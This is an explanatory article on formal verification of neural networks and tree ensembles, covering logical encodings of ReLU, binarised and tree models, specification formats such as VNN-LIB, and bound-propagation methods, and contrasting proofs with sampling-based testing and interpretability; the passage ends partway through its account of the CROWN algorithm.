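# Formal verification and formal explanation of neural networks: what logic can guarantee and sampling cannot

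## What is the difference between testing a model and proving something about it?

Formal verification of a machine-learning model uses logic to prove that the model behaves in a stated way on every input of a stated kind. A program translates the trained model and the desired behaviour into a logical formula. A second program, called a solver, then either proves that no input breaks the desired behaviour or finds one that does. Testing, the more familiar alternative, means running the model on a collection of inputs and checking the outputs.

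Engineers verified computer chips and ordinary software this way long before anyone tried it on trained models. Formal methods also work on a neural network, even though no programmer wrote its instructions, because it carries out a precise sequence of arithmetic steps. Still, most of what people believe about trained models rests on samples, including most explanations of why a model gave a particular answer.

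### Networks and trees as functions

A trained neural network is a function with fixed parameters. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines it as a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants called biases, and applies an activation function. The most important activation function here is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A network built from ReLUs is piecewise linear, meaning that for any fixed pattern of which neurons are on and off, the output is a linear expression in the inputs.

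One of Bollig's examples is a network small enough to work through by hand, with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, three ReLU neurons and one output. The neurons compute max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂) and max(0, −x₂), and the output adds the first two and subtracts the third. Since max(0, x₂) − max(0, −x₂) is x₂, the output equals max(0, x₁ − x₂) + x₂, which is the larger of the two inputs for every pair of real numbers.

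Bollig then keeps the same structure but uses untidy weights like those that training produces. On the inputs (3, 2), (4, 9) and (4, 93), the second network returns 3.049, 9.026 and 92.79, so after three tests it looks like a slightly inaccurate maximum function. But its output is at least 0.07 on every input, because all three neurons feed the output with positive weights (0.24, 0.84 and 0.97), the final bias is 0.07, and a ReLU never produces a negative number. At (−5, −5), it returns 0.07 instead of −5. A tester who tried only positive numbers could miss this failure indefinitely, but reasoning about the weights reveals it.

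A decision tree is a simpler kind of function. It applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input, such as whether income is above 30,000. Each result determines the next test, until the input reaches a leaf that holds the prediction. A tree ensemble, such as a random forest, combines many trees by taking a vote or adding up their outputs. A single tree is easy to read, but an ensemble of several hundred is not, because its prediction depends on which combination of leaves an input reaches.

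### What a specification contains

To prove something about a model, a verifier needs a specification, which consists of a set of allowed inputs, often called the input region, and a condition that the outputs must meet. The most widely studied specification is local robustness, which requires the predicted class to stay the same for every input within a set distance of a given input. For example, the input region might contain every photograph that differs from a given one by at most a small amount in each pixel.

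Other specifications come from the task. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studies ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its 45 small networks take in the distance to another aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and score five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. One specification requires that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Bollig adds fairness and equivalence properties. The fairness property requires that two loan applicants who differ only in sensitive features get the same decision. The equivalence property requires that a small network agree with a large one throughout a region, so that the small one can safely replace the large one.

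Many desirable properties cannot be stated formally. Nobody can write down which arrays of pixels show a dog, and Bollig remarks that anyone who could would probably not need the network. Testing has the advantage here because a person can mark the wrong labels on a thousand photographs without defining "dog".

### Why an unsatisfiable formula is a proof

A formula is satisfiable if some choice of values for its variables makes it true. The formula "(p or q) and (not p)" has two clauses, and setting p to false and q to true satisfies both. Shortening the first clause to p gives "p and not p", which is unsatisfiable because no value of p makes it true. A SAT solver determines whether a formula is satisfiable when its variables can only be true or false. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver also handles arithmetic, so its clauses can be "x > 3" and "x < 2". We can prove that no real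 number satisfies both without trying each one, because together the clauses imply that 3 is less than 2.

Verification uses this to prove a property by searching for a violation of it. Suppose the goal is to show that every allowed input x gives a good output f(x). The standard method, described in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026), is to give the solver a formula stating that x is allowed and f(x) is bad. If the formula is satisfiable, the solution is a counterexample that anyone can check by running it through the model. If it is unsatisfiable, no bad input exists in the allowed region, even though the region contains infinitely many points. For Bollig's second network, "the output is below 0.07" has no solution, while "the output differs from the larger input by more than 1" has many, including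 (−5, −5). This method requires writing the trained model as a formula, which is possible for ReLU networks and trees.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Some fast verifiers compute guaranteed limits on the outputs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that these verifiers are sound but not complete, because they return "unknown" when the limits are too loose to decide whether the property holds. Complete verifiers can be slow. Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm avoids exponential running time in the worst case. When they checked one property on all 45 ACAS Xu networks, their solver proved it for 41 and ran out of time on the other four.

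Any failure a test finds is real, but a method that treats a clean run of tests as a proof is unsound.

### What a clean run of tests establishes

A test run with no failures is still evidence that failures are rare. Let p be the probability that the model fails on an input drawn at random from some distribution. The chance that n independent draws all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Values of p that make this chance less than 5% can be rejected at 95% confidence, so the upper limit on p is where (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms, with ln 0.05 close to −3 and ln(1 − p) close to −p for small p, gives p ≈ 3/n. After 1,000 passes and no failures, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug safety specialists use the same "rule of 3" to estimate an upper limit on the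 risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial had.

The rule requires a very large number of tests when failures have to be very rare. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the calculation to self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars do no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about twelve and a half years of driving around the clock.

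The bound also applies only to the distribution that supplied the samples. Suppose a model fails on a small region of inputs that holds one millionth of the probability. The chance that 10,000 random samples include at least one input from that region is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1%, so about 99 out of 100 such tests would miss it. A 95% chance of sampling the region requires around three million samples. If inputs in use arrive at random from the same distribution, a one-in-a-million fault may be tolerable. But the region's rarity gives little protection against an adversary, who does not choose inputs at random. Someone who has the weights can calculate which small changes to an input push the output towards an error, apply them, and reuse the result as often as they like.

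The earliest experiment in the field shows the gap between average accuracy and worst-case behaviour. Pulina and Tacchella, in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a network with just three hidden neurons to predict the position of a robot arm's tip along one axis from six joint angles. In all 141 training examples, the tip lay within 0.35 metres of the centre, the range they regarded as safe. To estimate the error, they left out each example in turn, retrained the network on the rest, and predicted the missing one. The median error was 2 centimetres and the largest was 12.3 centimetres, which they said practitioners would find very satisfactory. Adding that largest error to the safe range suggests predictions of up to about 0.47 metres. But their verifier found joint angles for which the network predicted a position beyond 0.55 metres,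 and it proved that no input could produce a prediction beyond 0.575 metres.

For one input found by the verifier, the simulator gave the arm's position as 0.17 metres and the network gave 0.484. Ten inputs that Pulina and Tacchella drew at random did not, on average, push the network out of range. Testing can work properly and still miss such an input. By the 3/n rule, even if a network passes on all 141 independent samples, its failure rate could still be about 2%, and an error estimate is not meant to bound the worst case.

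ACAS Xu is a higher-stakes example of the same pattern. Earlier certification work on the system included 1.5 million simulated encounters. If all of them had passed and been independent, the rule would put the failure rate below two in a million for encounters of the simulated kind. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for networks whose inputs vary continuously, and they proved for 42 of the networks that "clear of conflict" never appears in the head-on situations they specified. They also found a counterexample to a different property, though simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy. Around one test point, their solver found an input that changed the advisory when each coordinate could shift by up to 0.05, and proved that no such input existed within 0.025. Testing might have found that input, but no finite number of samples could have proved that there was none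 within the smaller range.

### Where interpretability relies on samples

Feature attribution gives each input feature a score meant to show how much it mattered to a prediction. LIME, one of the best-known methods, runs the model on many randomly altered copies of the input and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies close to the original. It uses the linear model's coefficients as the scores. SHAP averages the change in the output when a feature's real value is put in, over many combinations of the other features, and usually fills the gaps with values from other data. Sampling is a reasonable way to estimate such scores because they are averages. But the scores don't justify concluding that the top three features are enough for the prediction, or that a feature with a score of zero is irrelevant, because both conclusions are claims about every possible setting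 of some features. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) makes such a claim explicit in its definition of an explanation. Part of the input explains the decision if every way of filling in the rest leaves the decision unchanged, and no smaller part of it does the same. Anchors, another sampling method, produces rules that look much like this, and *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) compares them to implicants, which in logic are conditions that guarantee a conclusion. But Anchors estimates from samples how often its rule holds, so it doesn't rule out exceptions.

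Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a network's weights and its activations (the internal values it computes on a given input), what algorithm the network runs. A typical finding is a circuit, a subset of components said to account for some behaviour. To check a circuit in a language model, researchers collect prompts that bring out the behaviour, such as sentences in which the model has to supply the right name. They then run the model while replacing the activations of components outside the circuit with other values, such as averages over many prompts or activations recorded on an altered prompt. This is called patching, and the circuit passes the check if the behaviour survives. Researchers therefore test only a sample of the possible prompts and replacement values. A single run is enough to settle a claim such as "removing this component changes the output on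 this prompt". But "these components are sufficient for the task" is a universal claim, which covers prompts nobody wrote and, on a strict reading, replacement values nobody tried. Testing can refute it with one bad prompt but can't prove it, however many prompts succeed.

### A short history

Pulina and Tacchella published their robot-arm work in 2010 and believed it to be the first formal verification of a machine-learning model of this type; the survey *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018) also dates the field from it. For some years, dedicated tools could handle only about 10 to 20 hidden neurons. Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues presented in 2017, could handle the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs each. Formal explanations followed in 2018, when Shih, Choi and Darwiche computed them for Bayesian network classifiers, which are models built from explicit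 probabilities. Later that year, in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (published at AAAI in 2019), Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva objected that most existing explanation methods were heuristics with no guarantee of coming close to a minimal explanation. Their own method works for any model that a solver can take in as a set of constraints, and they demonstrated it on neural networks.

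## How is a trained model turned into a logical formula?

A program translates a trained model into a formula by creating a variable for each input, output and most of the intermediate values, then adding constraints that force these variables to take the values the model would compute.

*Trustable Explainable AI* (Marques-Silva, 2026) defines when such a translation is exact. For each input, at least one choice of the intermediate values must satisfy the formula and give the class that the model predicts, and no choice that satisfies the formula may give any other class. If no choice satisfies the formula for some input, the solver cannot find that input and may report a property as proved even though the input violates it. If a satisfying choice gives another class, the error is less dangerous because it causes only false alarms, in which the solver returns a "counterexample" for which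 the model actually satisfies the property.

### ReLU networks

Most of a ReLU network needs no translation. A neuron's weighted sum is already a linear equation, and so are convolutions, average pooling and the shortcut connections that skip layers. The ReLU itself is harder because it follows a different rule on each side of zero. For a neuron with weighted sum z and output h, Bollig writes the two rules as a disjunction:

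(z ≤ 0 and h = 0) or (z > 0 and h = z)

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show a complete formula. Let x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, let h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and let the output be y = h₁ + h₂. To prove that y never exceeds 2.5, a verifier gives the solver the formula for "y can exceed 2.5":

- −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1
- z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂
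- (z₁ ≤ 0 and h₁ = 0) or (z₁ > 0 and h₁ = z₁)
- (z₂ ≤ 0 and h₂ = 0) or (z₂ > 0 and h₂ = z₂)
- y = h₁ + h₂
- y > 2.5

The first line describes the allowed inputs, the last line describes the bad output, and the lines between them describe the network. No values satisfy all six lines. Separate limits on z₁ and z₂ are not enough to show this, because each can reach 2, which would allow y to reach 4.

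In a deeper network, the outputs of each layer become the inputs in the next layer's constraints. Each neuron adds one equation and one disjunction, so the number of constraints grows in proportion to the number of neurons. But the number of ways to choose one side of every disjunction doubles with each neuron. For one of the 300-ReLU collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified, it is 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰.

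A cleverer encoding is unlikely to remove this difficulty, because verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Bollig proves that it is at least as hard as SAT by turning any SAT problem with three literals per clause into a question about a ReLU network. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − r₁ − r₂ − r₃) is 0 when all three are 0 and 1 otherwise, matching the clause "r₁ or r₂ or r₃". The sum of k such expressions is k exactly when every clause is true. A second expression, ReLU(r − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − r) − 0.5, is 0 only when r is 0 or 1, so requiring it to be 0 rules out fractional inputs.

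### Replacing "or" with a 0/1 variable

SMT solvers accept disjunctions, but mixed-integer programming solvers do not. These are programs that industry uses for scheduling and planning, and they need a list of linear inequalities that must all hold, in which some variables may be restricted to whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, express a ReLU in this form. They first compute a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the neuron's weighted sum z over the allowed inputs. If l is negative and u is positive, they add a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

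h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

When a is 1, the last inequality becomes h ≤ z, so h ≥ z forces h to equal z. When a is 0, the third inequality becomes h ≤ 0, so h must be 0, and h ≥ z means z is not positive. In the two-neuron network, both weighted sums lie between −2 and 2, so the constraints for the first neuron are h₁ ≥ 0, h₁ ≥ z₁, h₁ ≤ 2a₁ and h₁ ≤ z₁ + 2(1 − a₁).

Any correct limits make this encoding exact, but tight limits make it much easier to solve. Mixed-integer solvers get their speed by temporarily letting a take fractional values, and loose limits then let h be far from its true value. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) contrasts these inequalities with a version from other work that replaces both −l and u with a single constant, the larger of the two. Suppose z can range from −1 to 9 and is currently 0, so the true output is 0.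 With fractional a, the inequalities of Tjeng and colleagues let h rise to 0.9, while the single-constant version lets it rise to 4.5.

Tight limits can also remove the 0/1 variable. If l is at least 0, the neuron is on throughout the region and h = z. If u is at most 0, it is always off and h = 0. Only an unstable neuron, which is on for some allowed inputs and off for others, needs the variable. Both neurons in the example are unstable. But if x₁ had to lie between 0.5 and 1, and x₂ between −0.4 and 0.4, both would always be on and y would be 2x₁.

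Tjeng and colleagues measured how much the limits affect solving time on a small classifier of handwritten digits. Solving took 0.08 seconds on average when they computed the limits for the small region around each image, compared with 56 seconds when they computed them for all possible images and imposed the small region only afterwards. They also verified networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, which was feasible because a large fraction of the neurons were stable. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) applies the same encoding to networks that control a system in a feedback loop.

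The same idea works for max pooling, a layer that outputs the largest of several values. Tjeng and colleagues give each value a 0/1 variable, require exactly one of these variables to be 1, and force the output to equal the value whose variable is 1. They drop any value whose upper limit is no higher than another value's lower limit, since it can never exceed that other value.

### Binarised networks as pure SAT problems

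A SAT solver cannot handle arithmetic, so it needs a network built almost entirely from two-valued quantities. In a binarised network, the weights and activations are −1 or 1, which saves memory and computing time on phones and embedded devices. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2017) translates such networks into SAT exactly.

A binarised neuron adds and subtracts its inputs, rescales the total using real-valued constants fixed in training, and outputs the sign of the result. These constants reduce to a single threshold on the total. Because the total is a whole number, the threshold can be rounded to a whole number without changing the output. In one example, a neuron with inputs x₁ and x₂ outputs 1 when x₁ − x₂ is at least about −1.27. Each input is 1 or −1, so the difference can only be −2, 0 or 2, and the neuron outputs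 1 unless x₁ is −1 and x₂ is 1. If "true" stands for 1 and "false" for −1, the neuron computes "x₁ or not x₂".

A neuron with more inputs becomes a counting constraint, in which the output is 1 exactly when at least D of the n inputs match the signs of their weights. Narodytska and colleagues express this in clauses by building a counter, which has a variable for each statement "at least j of the first i literals are true", where a literal is a variable or its negation. This statement holds if at least j of the first i − 1 literals are true, or if the i-th literal is true and so are at least j − 1 of those before it. The counter needs roughly n × D extra variables, so a neuron with 200 inputs and a threshold D of 100 needs about 20,000.

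Even so, the SAT version of the network settled 180 cases when Narodytska and colleagues tested robustness on 200 images of digits, allowing each pixel to change by one grey level. An integer-programming version of the same network settled 130.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, avoided the counters by modifying the solver to accept counting constraints directly and keep running totals of how many literals are already true or false. They report that this made verification more than a hundred times faster than with an unmodified SAT solver. They also kept more detail in the input image. If a pixel can take whole-number values from a to b, they give it b − a true-or-false variables and define its value as the number of true variables plus a. With three variables, the value a + 2 could be written in three ways, so they add ordering clauses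 that allow each variable to be true only if the previous one is, which leaves exactly one way to write each value.

Jia and Rinard also trained their networks to suit the solver, with many zero weights and low thresholds. When each pixel of a digit could change by up to a tenth of the full brightness range, checking one image took 0.016 seconds on average. An earlier exact verifier took 5.5 seconds on an ordinary network of the same architecture. It spent most of that time building the formula, because it has to recompute the limits l and u for each image. The SAT encoding of a binarised network doesn't need these limits and can be reused.

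This speed came with lower accuracy. The binarised network was provably right throughout the region for 89% of the digits, against 94% for the ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the figures were 26% and 46% when each colour value could change by up to 2/255, and 19% and 20% when it could change by up to 8/255.

### Softmax, attention and normalisation

Some common layers that seem non-linear are linear once the network is trained. Batch normalisation, for example, rescales a neuron's value using a mean and a standard deviation, which depend on the current batch during training but are constants afterwards. Layer normalisation, which is common in transformers (the architecture behind today's language models), computes the mean and standard deviation from the current activations even after training, so the formula contains a division by a square root that depends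 on the input.

Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. A verifier can usually leave out a softmax at the end of a classifier, because the class with the highest score also has the highest probability. Jia and Rinard treat the layer before the softmax as their networks' output. With two classes, even the condition "the probability of class A is at least 0.9" is linear, because it means that A's score exceeds B's by at least ln 9, about 2.2. With three or more classes, the condition involves a sum of exponentials.

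Attention, the central operation of a transformer, puts a softmax in the middle of the network, where it cannot be left out. For each position in a text, the model multiplies a vector computed from that position with vectors computed from other positions, turns the results into weights with a softmax, and uses the weights to average another set of vectors. The formula is no longer linear, because attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, while an ordinary layer only multiplies by constant weights. Bollig notes that Alfred Tarski proved that real arithmetic with multiplication is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can settle every question in it, but the improved algorithm Bollig cites takes doubly exponential time. Tarski's result also doesn't cover the exponentials in the softmax.

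Practical verifiers therefore usually replace these operations with linear upper and lower bounds. For example, if p and q both lie between 0 and 1, their product is at least 0, at least p + q − 1, and no more than either p or q. At p = q = 0.5, these bounds allow anything from 0 to 0.5, though the true product is 0.25. The resulting formula allows every behavior of the network and some that the network cannot produce, so a solution may be a false alarm.

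This is why a tool can accept a transformer without being complete for it. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in the 2025 competition, say that it handles softmax and transformers, but they claim completeness only for ReLU networks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Another response is to redesign the transformer so that it is easier to encode.

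### Writing down the property

The rest of the formula describes the allowed inputs and the negated property. For local robustness, the allowed inputs are usually a box around an image, with two inequalities for each pixel. The negated property is a disjunction. For an image of a 3, it is true if the score for 0 is higher than the score for 3, or the score for 1 is, and so on through the nine other digits. Mixed-integer solvers can handle any property built from linear conditions with "and" and "or".

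Kaulen and colleagues explain that the competition's specification files also describe counterexamples instead of the desired behaviour. If someone forgot to negate the desired behaviour, the solver would report "satisfiable" as soon as it found a single input on which the network behaved well, and the user would learn almost nothing about the other inputs.

Users rarely write out the network's constraints themselves. They supply the network in one file, in the ONNX format (Open Neural Network Exchange), and the property in another, in a language called VNN-LIB. The verifier reads both and builds whatever encoding it needs. After a line giving the version, the VNN-LIB 2.0 file for the two-neuron example would contain the following:

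```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X float32 [2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))

(assert (and (>= X[0] -1.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] -1.0) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
(assert (> Y[0] 2.5))
```

Here `X[0]` and `X[1]` stand for x₁ and x₂. The hidden neurons do not appear because they are in the ONNX file. Keeping the two files separate lets the verifier work on the deployed file itself instead of a copy rewritten for the solver.

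Daggitt (2025) announced this version on 14 December 2025 in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) explains why the first version needed replacing. That version had no formal grammar, so tools accepted incompatible variants of the language. It did not precisely define the mathematical problem that a file stood for, so nobody could prove that a verifier answered the right question. Users also could not state a number type, although networks normally run in rounded floating-point arithmetic while many solvers treat their values as exact real numbers. In the new version, each declaration includes a type, such as `float32` above. A file can also refer to hidden layers, so users can state properties of a network's internal values.

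ONNX still has no formal definition of what its operations compute. A working group began writing one for part of the format in 2024, but Roy and colleagues report that it has not announced a release date. They worked around the missing definition by listing what any model format must define before VNN-LIB can be used with it. They then checked the consistency of their definitions in Agda, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

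### Properties that compare two runs

Local robustness concerns one run of the network, because the original image is fixed and its class is known. Other properties compare two runs, neither of which is known in advance. A verifier handles these by including two copies of the network in the formula, each with its own variables.

In the two-neuron network, we might require that raising x₁ while keeping x₂ fixed never lowers the output, a property called monotonicity. To check it, a verifier gives the second copy inputs x₁′ and x₂′ and output y′, and looks for a solution to x₁′ ≥ x₁, x₂′ = x₂ and y′ < y. None exists, because both hidden neurons add x₁, so raising it never lowers either one. The same check fails for x₂ because, with x₁ = 0, raising x₂ from −1 to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0.

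For the fairness property from Bollig's notes, the two copies stand for the two loan applicants. The formula requires their permitted features to be equal and their decisions to differ, so a solution is a pair of applicants whom the network treats unequally. Proving that no such pair exists does not rule out indirect discrimination, because a permitted feature such as an address may be closely related to a sensitive one.

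The formula for equivalence contains two different networks that share the same inputs, and the negated property is that their answers differ. Narodytska and colleagues propose this check for compressed or otherwise altered networks. The formula for global robustness contains two copies of the same network, and the property is that any two nearby inputs in the region get the same class.

A second copy doubles the number of ReLUs. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB also allowed only one network per file, so users had to merge the copies into a single ONNX model that differed from the one they deployed. Version 2.0 lets them declare several networks and mark one as `equal-to` another (the same file) or `isomorphic-to` another (the same structure with different weights, as after retraining). A verifier can then reuse limits from one copy for the other. Roy and colleagues expect this to improve efficiency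 drastically.

### Decision trees and forests

Trees are easier to encode because they use numbers only in comparisons. Consider a forest of three trees that vote on a loan, with income and debt in thousands:

1. Yes if income is above 50.
2. Yes if debt is at most 20.
3. Yes if income is above 50 and debt is at most 40.

Income matters only in relation to 50, and debt only in relation to 20 and 40, so three true-or-false variables are enough to describe any applicant: I₅₀ for "income is above 50", D₂₀ for "debt is at most 20", and D₄₀ for "debt is at most 40". The encoding also needs the ordering clause "not D₂₀, or D₄₀", because a debt of at most 20 is also at most 40. Jia and Rinard's ordering clauses for pixel values serve the same purpose.

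The ordering clause rules out impossible applicants. Suppose someone asks whether trees 1 and 2 can return yes while tree 3 returns no. Trees 1 and 2 return yes only if I₅₀ and D₂₀ are true, and tree 3 then returns no only if D₄₀ is false. Without the ordering clause, a solver would accept these values, which describe an applicant whose debt is both at most 20 and above 40.

The next step is to encode the trees. In general, each leaf gets its own variable, which is true exactly when every test on the path to that leaf has the required result. For any input, exactly one leaf variable in each tree is true. *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) numbers the nodes of a small tree so that the path 1, 2, 5 identifies the leaf that predicts 0. Tree 3 has three leaves: one for incomes of at most 50, and two for higher incomes, split by whether the debt is above 40. In this small forest,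 one variable per tree is enough, with T₁ equal to I₅₀, T₂ equal to D₂₀, and T₃ equal to "I₅₀ and D₄₀".

The vote is a counting constraint. The forest approves the loan when at least two of T₁, T₂ and T₃ are true, and otherwise refuses it. Three clauses encode a refusal: "not T₁ or not T₂", "not T₁ or not T₃", and "not T₂ or not T₃". Larger forests can use counters like those for binarised neurons.

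Suppose the bank wants to prove that every applicant with an income above 50 and a debt of at most 40 gets the loan. It sets I₅₀ and D₄₀ to true in the formula and requires that the forest refuse. I₅₀ makes T₁ true, and I₅₀ and D₄₀ together make T₃ true. This violates the clause "not T₁ or not T₃", so the formula is unsatisfiable, which proves the property for every such applicant.

Without the condition on debt, the formula requires only that I₅₀ is true and that the forest refuses. T₁ is still true, so the clauses for refusal force T₂ and T₃ to be false. With I₅₀ true, T₃ can be false only if D₄₀ is false. Any applicant with income above 50 and debt above 40 satisfies the formula, such as one with income of 60 and debt of 45. Running the forest on this applicant confirms the counterexample, since only tree 1 returns yes.

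### Boosted trees

In a boosted ensemble, each leaf holds a number and the model adds up the numbers from all the trees. Suppose the three trees keep their tests but add the following amounts to a score, and the model approves the loan when the score is above 0:

| Tree | Added for yes | Added for no |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.9 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.5 |

If all three trees return no, the score is −1.9. Changing tree 1 to yes raises it by 0.9, tree 2 by 1.7, and tree 3 by 0.9. Multiplied by ten, the condition for approval is 9T₁ + 17T₂ + 9T₃ > 19, where each variable is 1 when true and 0 when false. This is a pseudo-Boolean constraint, a counting constraint with weights.

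The property that held for the voting forest now fails. An applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 30 gets a yes from trees 1 and 3, which together contribute only 18. The score is 0.3 − 0.8 + 0.4 = −0.1, so the model refuses the loan. The tests in the trees have not changed, so someone who reads only the tests could easily miss the difference.

An SMT solver can treat the weighted sum as ordinary arithmetic, and a mixed-integer solver can treat the leaf variables as 0/1 variables. A MaxSAT solver takes hard clauses, which must hold, and weighted soft clauses, and minimizes the total weight of the soft clauses it violates. It can find the lowest score that any allowed applicant could receive if the trees and the conditions on the applicant are hard clauses and the leaf values are weights. The bank's property is proved if that lowest score is above 0, but here it is −0.1. Marques-Silva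 credits MaxSAT solvers and careful encodings with making it possible to compute formal explanations for fairly complex ensembles.

### How robust is a tree ensemble?

These encodings can also prove robustness. For example, the voting forest approves an applicant with an income of 65 and a debt of 30. If each number changes by at most 10, income stays at 55 or more and debt at 40 or less, so trees 1 and 3 still return yes and the decision cannot change. The limit of 10 is the largest that works, because only tree 1 returns yes when debt is just above 40.

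This limit is easy to find for a single tree. Each leaf covers a box of inputs, defined by a range for each feature. A program can calculate the distance from the given input to the box of every leaf with a different prediction, then take the smallest. Chen, Zhang and colleagues show in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019) that this takes time proportional to the size of the tree.

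With several trees, the program has to consider combinations of leaves, and many of these are impossible. The three loan trees have two, two and three leaves, which makes twelve combinations, but only five can occur. A hundred trees with 64 leaves each have more than 10¹⁸⁰ combinations. The general problem is NP-complete. It is at least as hard as SAT because a forest can encode any SAT problem with k clauses of three literals each. Each clause becomes a small tree that returns yes when the clause is true, and k − 1 additional trees always return no. A majority of the 2k − 1 trees can then return yes only if every clause is true, so finding an input for which the forest returns yes solves the SAT problem.

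Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2016), used a mixed-integer encoding much like the one above to find the smallest input change that alters an ensemble's prediction. The encoding represents threshold tests as 0/1 variables with ordering constraints between them, and selects one leaf per tree. In their tests on handwritten digits, both random forests and boosted trees were extremely easy to fool. The method gives exact answers, but its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the ensemble.

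Chen and colleagues used the geometry of the boxes instead. If every two boxes in a group overlap, all of them share a point, because the same is true of their ranges along each feature. A combination of leaves is therefore possible whenever every two of its leaves are compatible. If compatible leaves are linked in a graph, the task becomes a search for a set with one leaf from each tree in which every two leaves are linked. When the number of features is small and fixed, the search takes polynomial time.

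For larger problems, they divide the trees into groups, find the worst possible total within each group, and add these totals. This ignores conflicts between groups, so it may underestimate the ensemble's robustness but never overestimates it. On ten datasets, their algorithm was hundreds of times faster than the mixed-integer approach and gave tight limits for boosted ensembles with hundreds of deep trees.

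Devos, Meert and Davis, in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2021), extended this kind of search beyond robustness. Their tool, Veritas, looks for the highest or lowest output that an ensemble can produce under conditions chosen by the user. It can stop at any time and give upper and lower bounds on the answer, which are often enough. For instance, a lower bound of 0.2 proves that a loan score stays above 0, even if the exact minimum is unknown.

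## How does a verifier prove that a formula has no solution?

The formula for the two-neuron network requires y to exceed 2.5, where y = h₁ + h₂, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and both inputs lie between −1 and 1. A verifier can prove this impossible by calculating an upper bound on y. If the bound is 2.5 or lower, the property holds. The true maximum of y is 2, so the bound can be up to 0.5 too high and still prove the property.

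### Interval bounds

The fastest method calculates a range for each value in the network, layer by layer. The upper limit of a weighted sum uses the upper limit of each input with a positive weight and the lower limit of each input with a negative weight. In the example, the weighted sums z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ each range from −2 to 2, which gives a limit of 4 on y, too loose to prove the property.

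For y to reach 4, both hidden neurons would have to output 2. The first outputs 2 only when x₂ is 1, and the second only when x₂ is −1. Intervals don't record that both neurons depend on the same x₂.

This kind of error compounds with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured this by replacing some of the more precise limits with interval limits inside two networks that classify digits. The final limits moved by less than 6 in the network with four layers of 256 neurons, but by almost 800 in the one with six such layers.

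### Straight lines instead of ranges

A better method bounds each neuron's output by a linear expression in its input. If z ranges from l to u and the neuron is unstable, the ReLU's graph never rises above the straight line that joins its two endpoints:

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

With l = −2 and u = 2, this becomes h ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding the two neurons gives y ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 2. The x₂ terms cancel in z₁ + z₂, leaving 2x₁, so y ≤ x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. This is closer, but still above 2.5.

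Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, extended this calculation to networks of any depth with an algorithm called CROWN, which works backwards from the output. To find an upper limit, CROWN writes the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values, then replaces each value with a line that lies above it if its weight is positive, or below it if its weight is negative. This gives a weighted sum of that layer's inputs, which are themselves weighted sums of the previous layer's values, so CROWN can repeat the step until only the network's inputs remain. It then finds the maximum of this linear expression over a box by setting each input to its upper limit if its coefficient is positive and to its lower limit otherwise.

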